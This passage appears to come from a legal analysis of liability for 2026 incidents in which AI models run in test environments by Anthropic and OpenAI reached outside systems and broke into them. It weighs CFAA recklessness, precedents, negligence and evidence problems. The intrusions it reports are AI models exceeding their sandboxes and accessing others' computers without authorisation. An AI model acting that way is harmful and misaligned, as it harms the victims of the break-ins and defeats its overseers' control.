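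Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, look for a way around this in the CFAA's recklessness provision. They argue that running a very capable hacking model with its safeguards off and some connection to the outside could count as recklessly disregarding a known risk. But the provision they quote applies to a person who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation and recklessly causes damage as a result. Recklessness about the damage is therefore enough only if the access was intentional, which their argument doesn't show.

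Their precedents don't fill the gap either. Robert Morris was convicted after he released a program that spread across university, government and military computers. He hadn't meant to cause so much damage, but he did mean the program to get into other people's machines. In the other case, a court allowed a claim against Porsche to proceed over a remote software update that had caused unintended damage, but Porsche had meant to send the update. Anthropic, however, thought it was running Claude in a closed environment. The theory fits OpenAI a little better, because OpenAI knew its models could reach one program with a link to the outside.

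Anthropic would find it harder to claim surprise a second time, because after July any company that runs such tests knows what can go wrong. Alston & Bird point out that ignored warnings and disabled safety controls could be evidence of an operator's state of mind.

Victims could also sue for negligence, which doesn't require intent. They would have to show that Anthropic failed to take reasonable care, and Anthropic's own statement that several further checks could have prevented the incidents would help them. Alston & Bird describe a recent California law that generally stops defendants from escaping civil liability solely because an AI system acted autonomously. If Anthropic were held liable, it might try to recover some of the cost from Irregular, which built the faulty environment, depending on their contract.

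A court could order Anthropic to hand over its logs, but a victim would have to know about the break-in before going to court. Lowenstein Sandler, another law firm, observes that the companies responsible for the summer's incidents held the main evidence and looked at it only after something else prompted them. At least some of Anthropic's victims learned of the intrusions months after the earliest activity, and only because Anthropic told them.

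Hugging Face did notice, and it contacted the FBI before OpenAI worked out that its own models were responsible. No lawsuit or criminal charge over Anthropic's July break-ins appears to have become public by early December. The two organisations that Anthropic initially reached were working with it on repairs and may have preferred that to suing.
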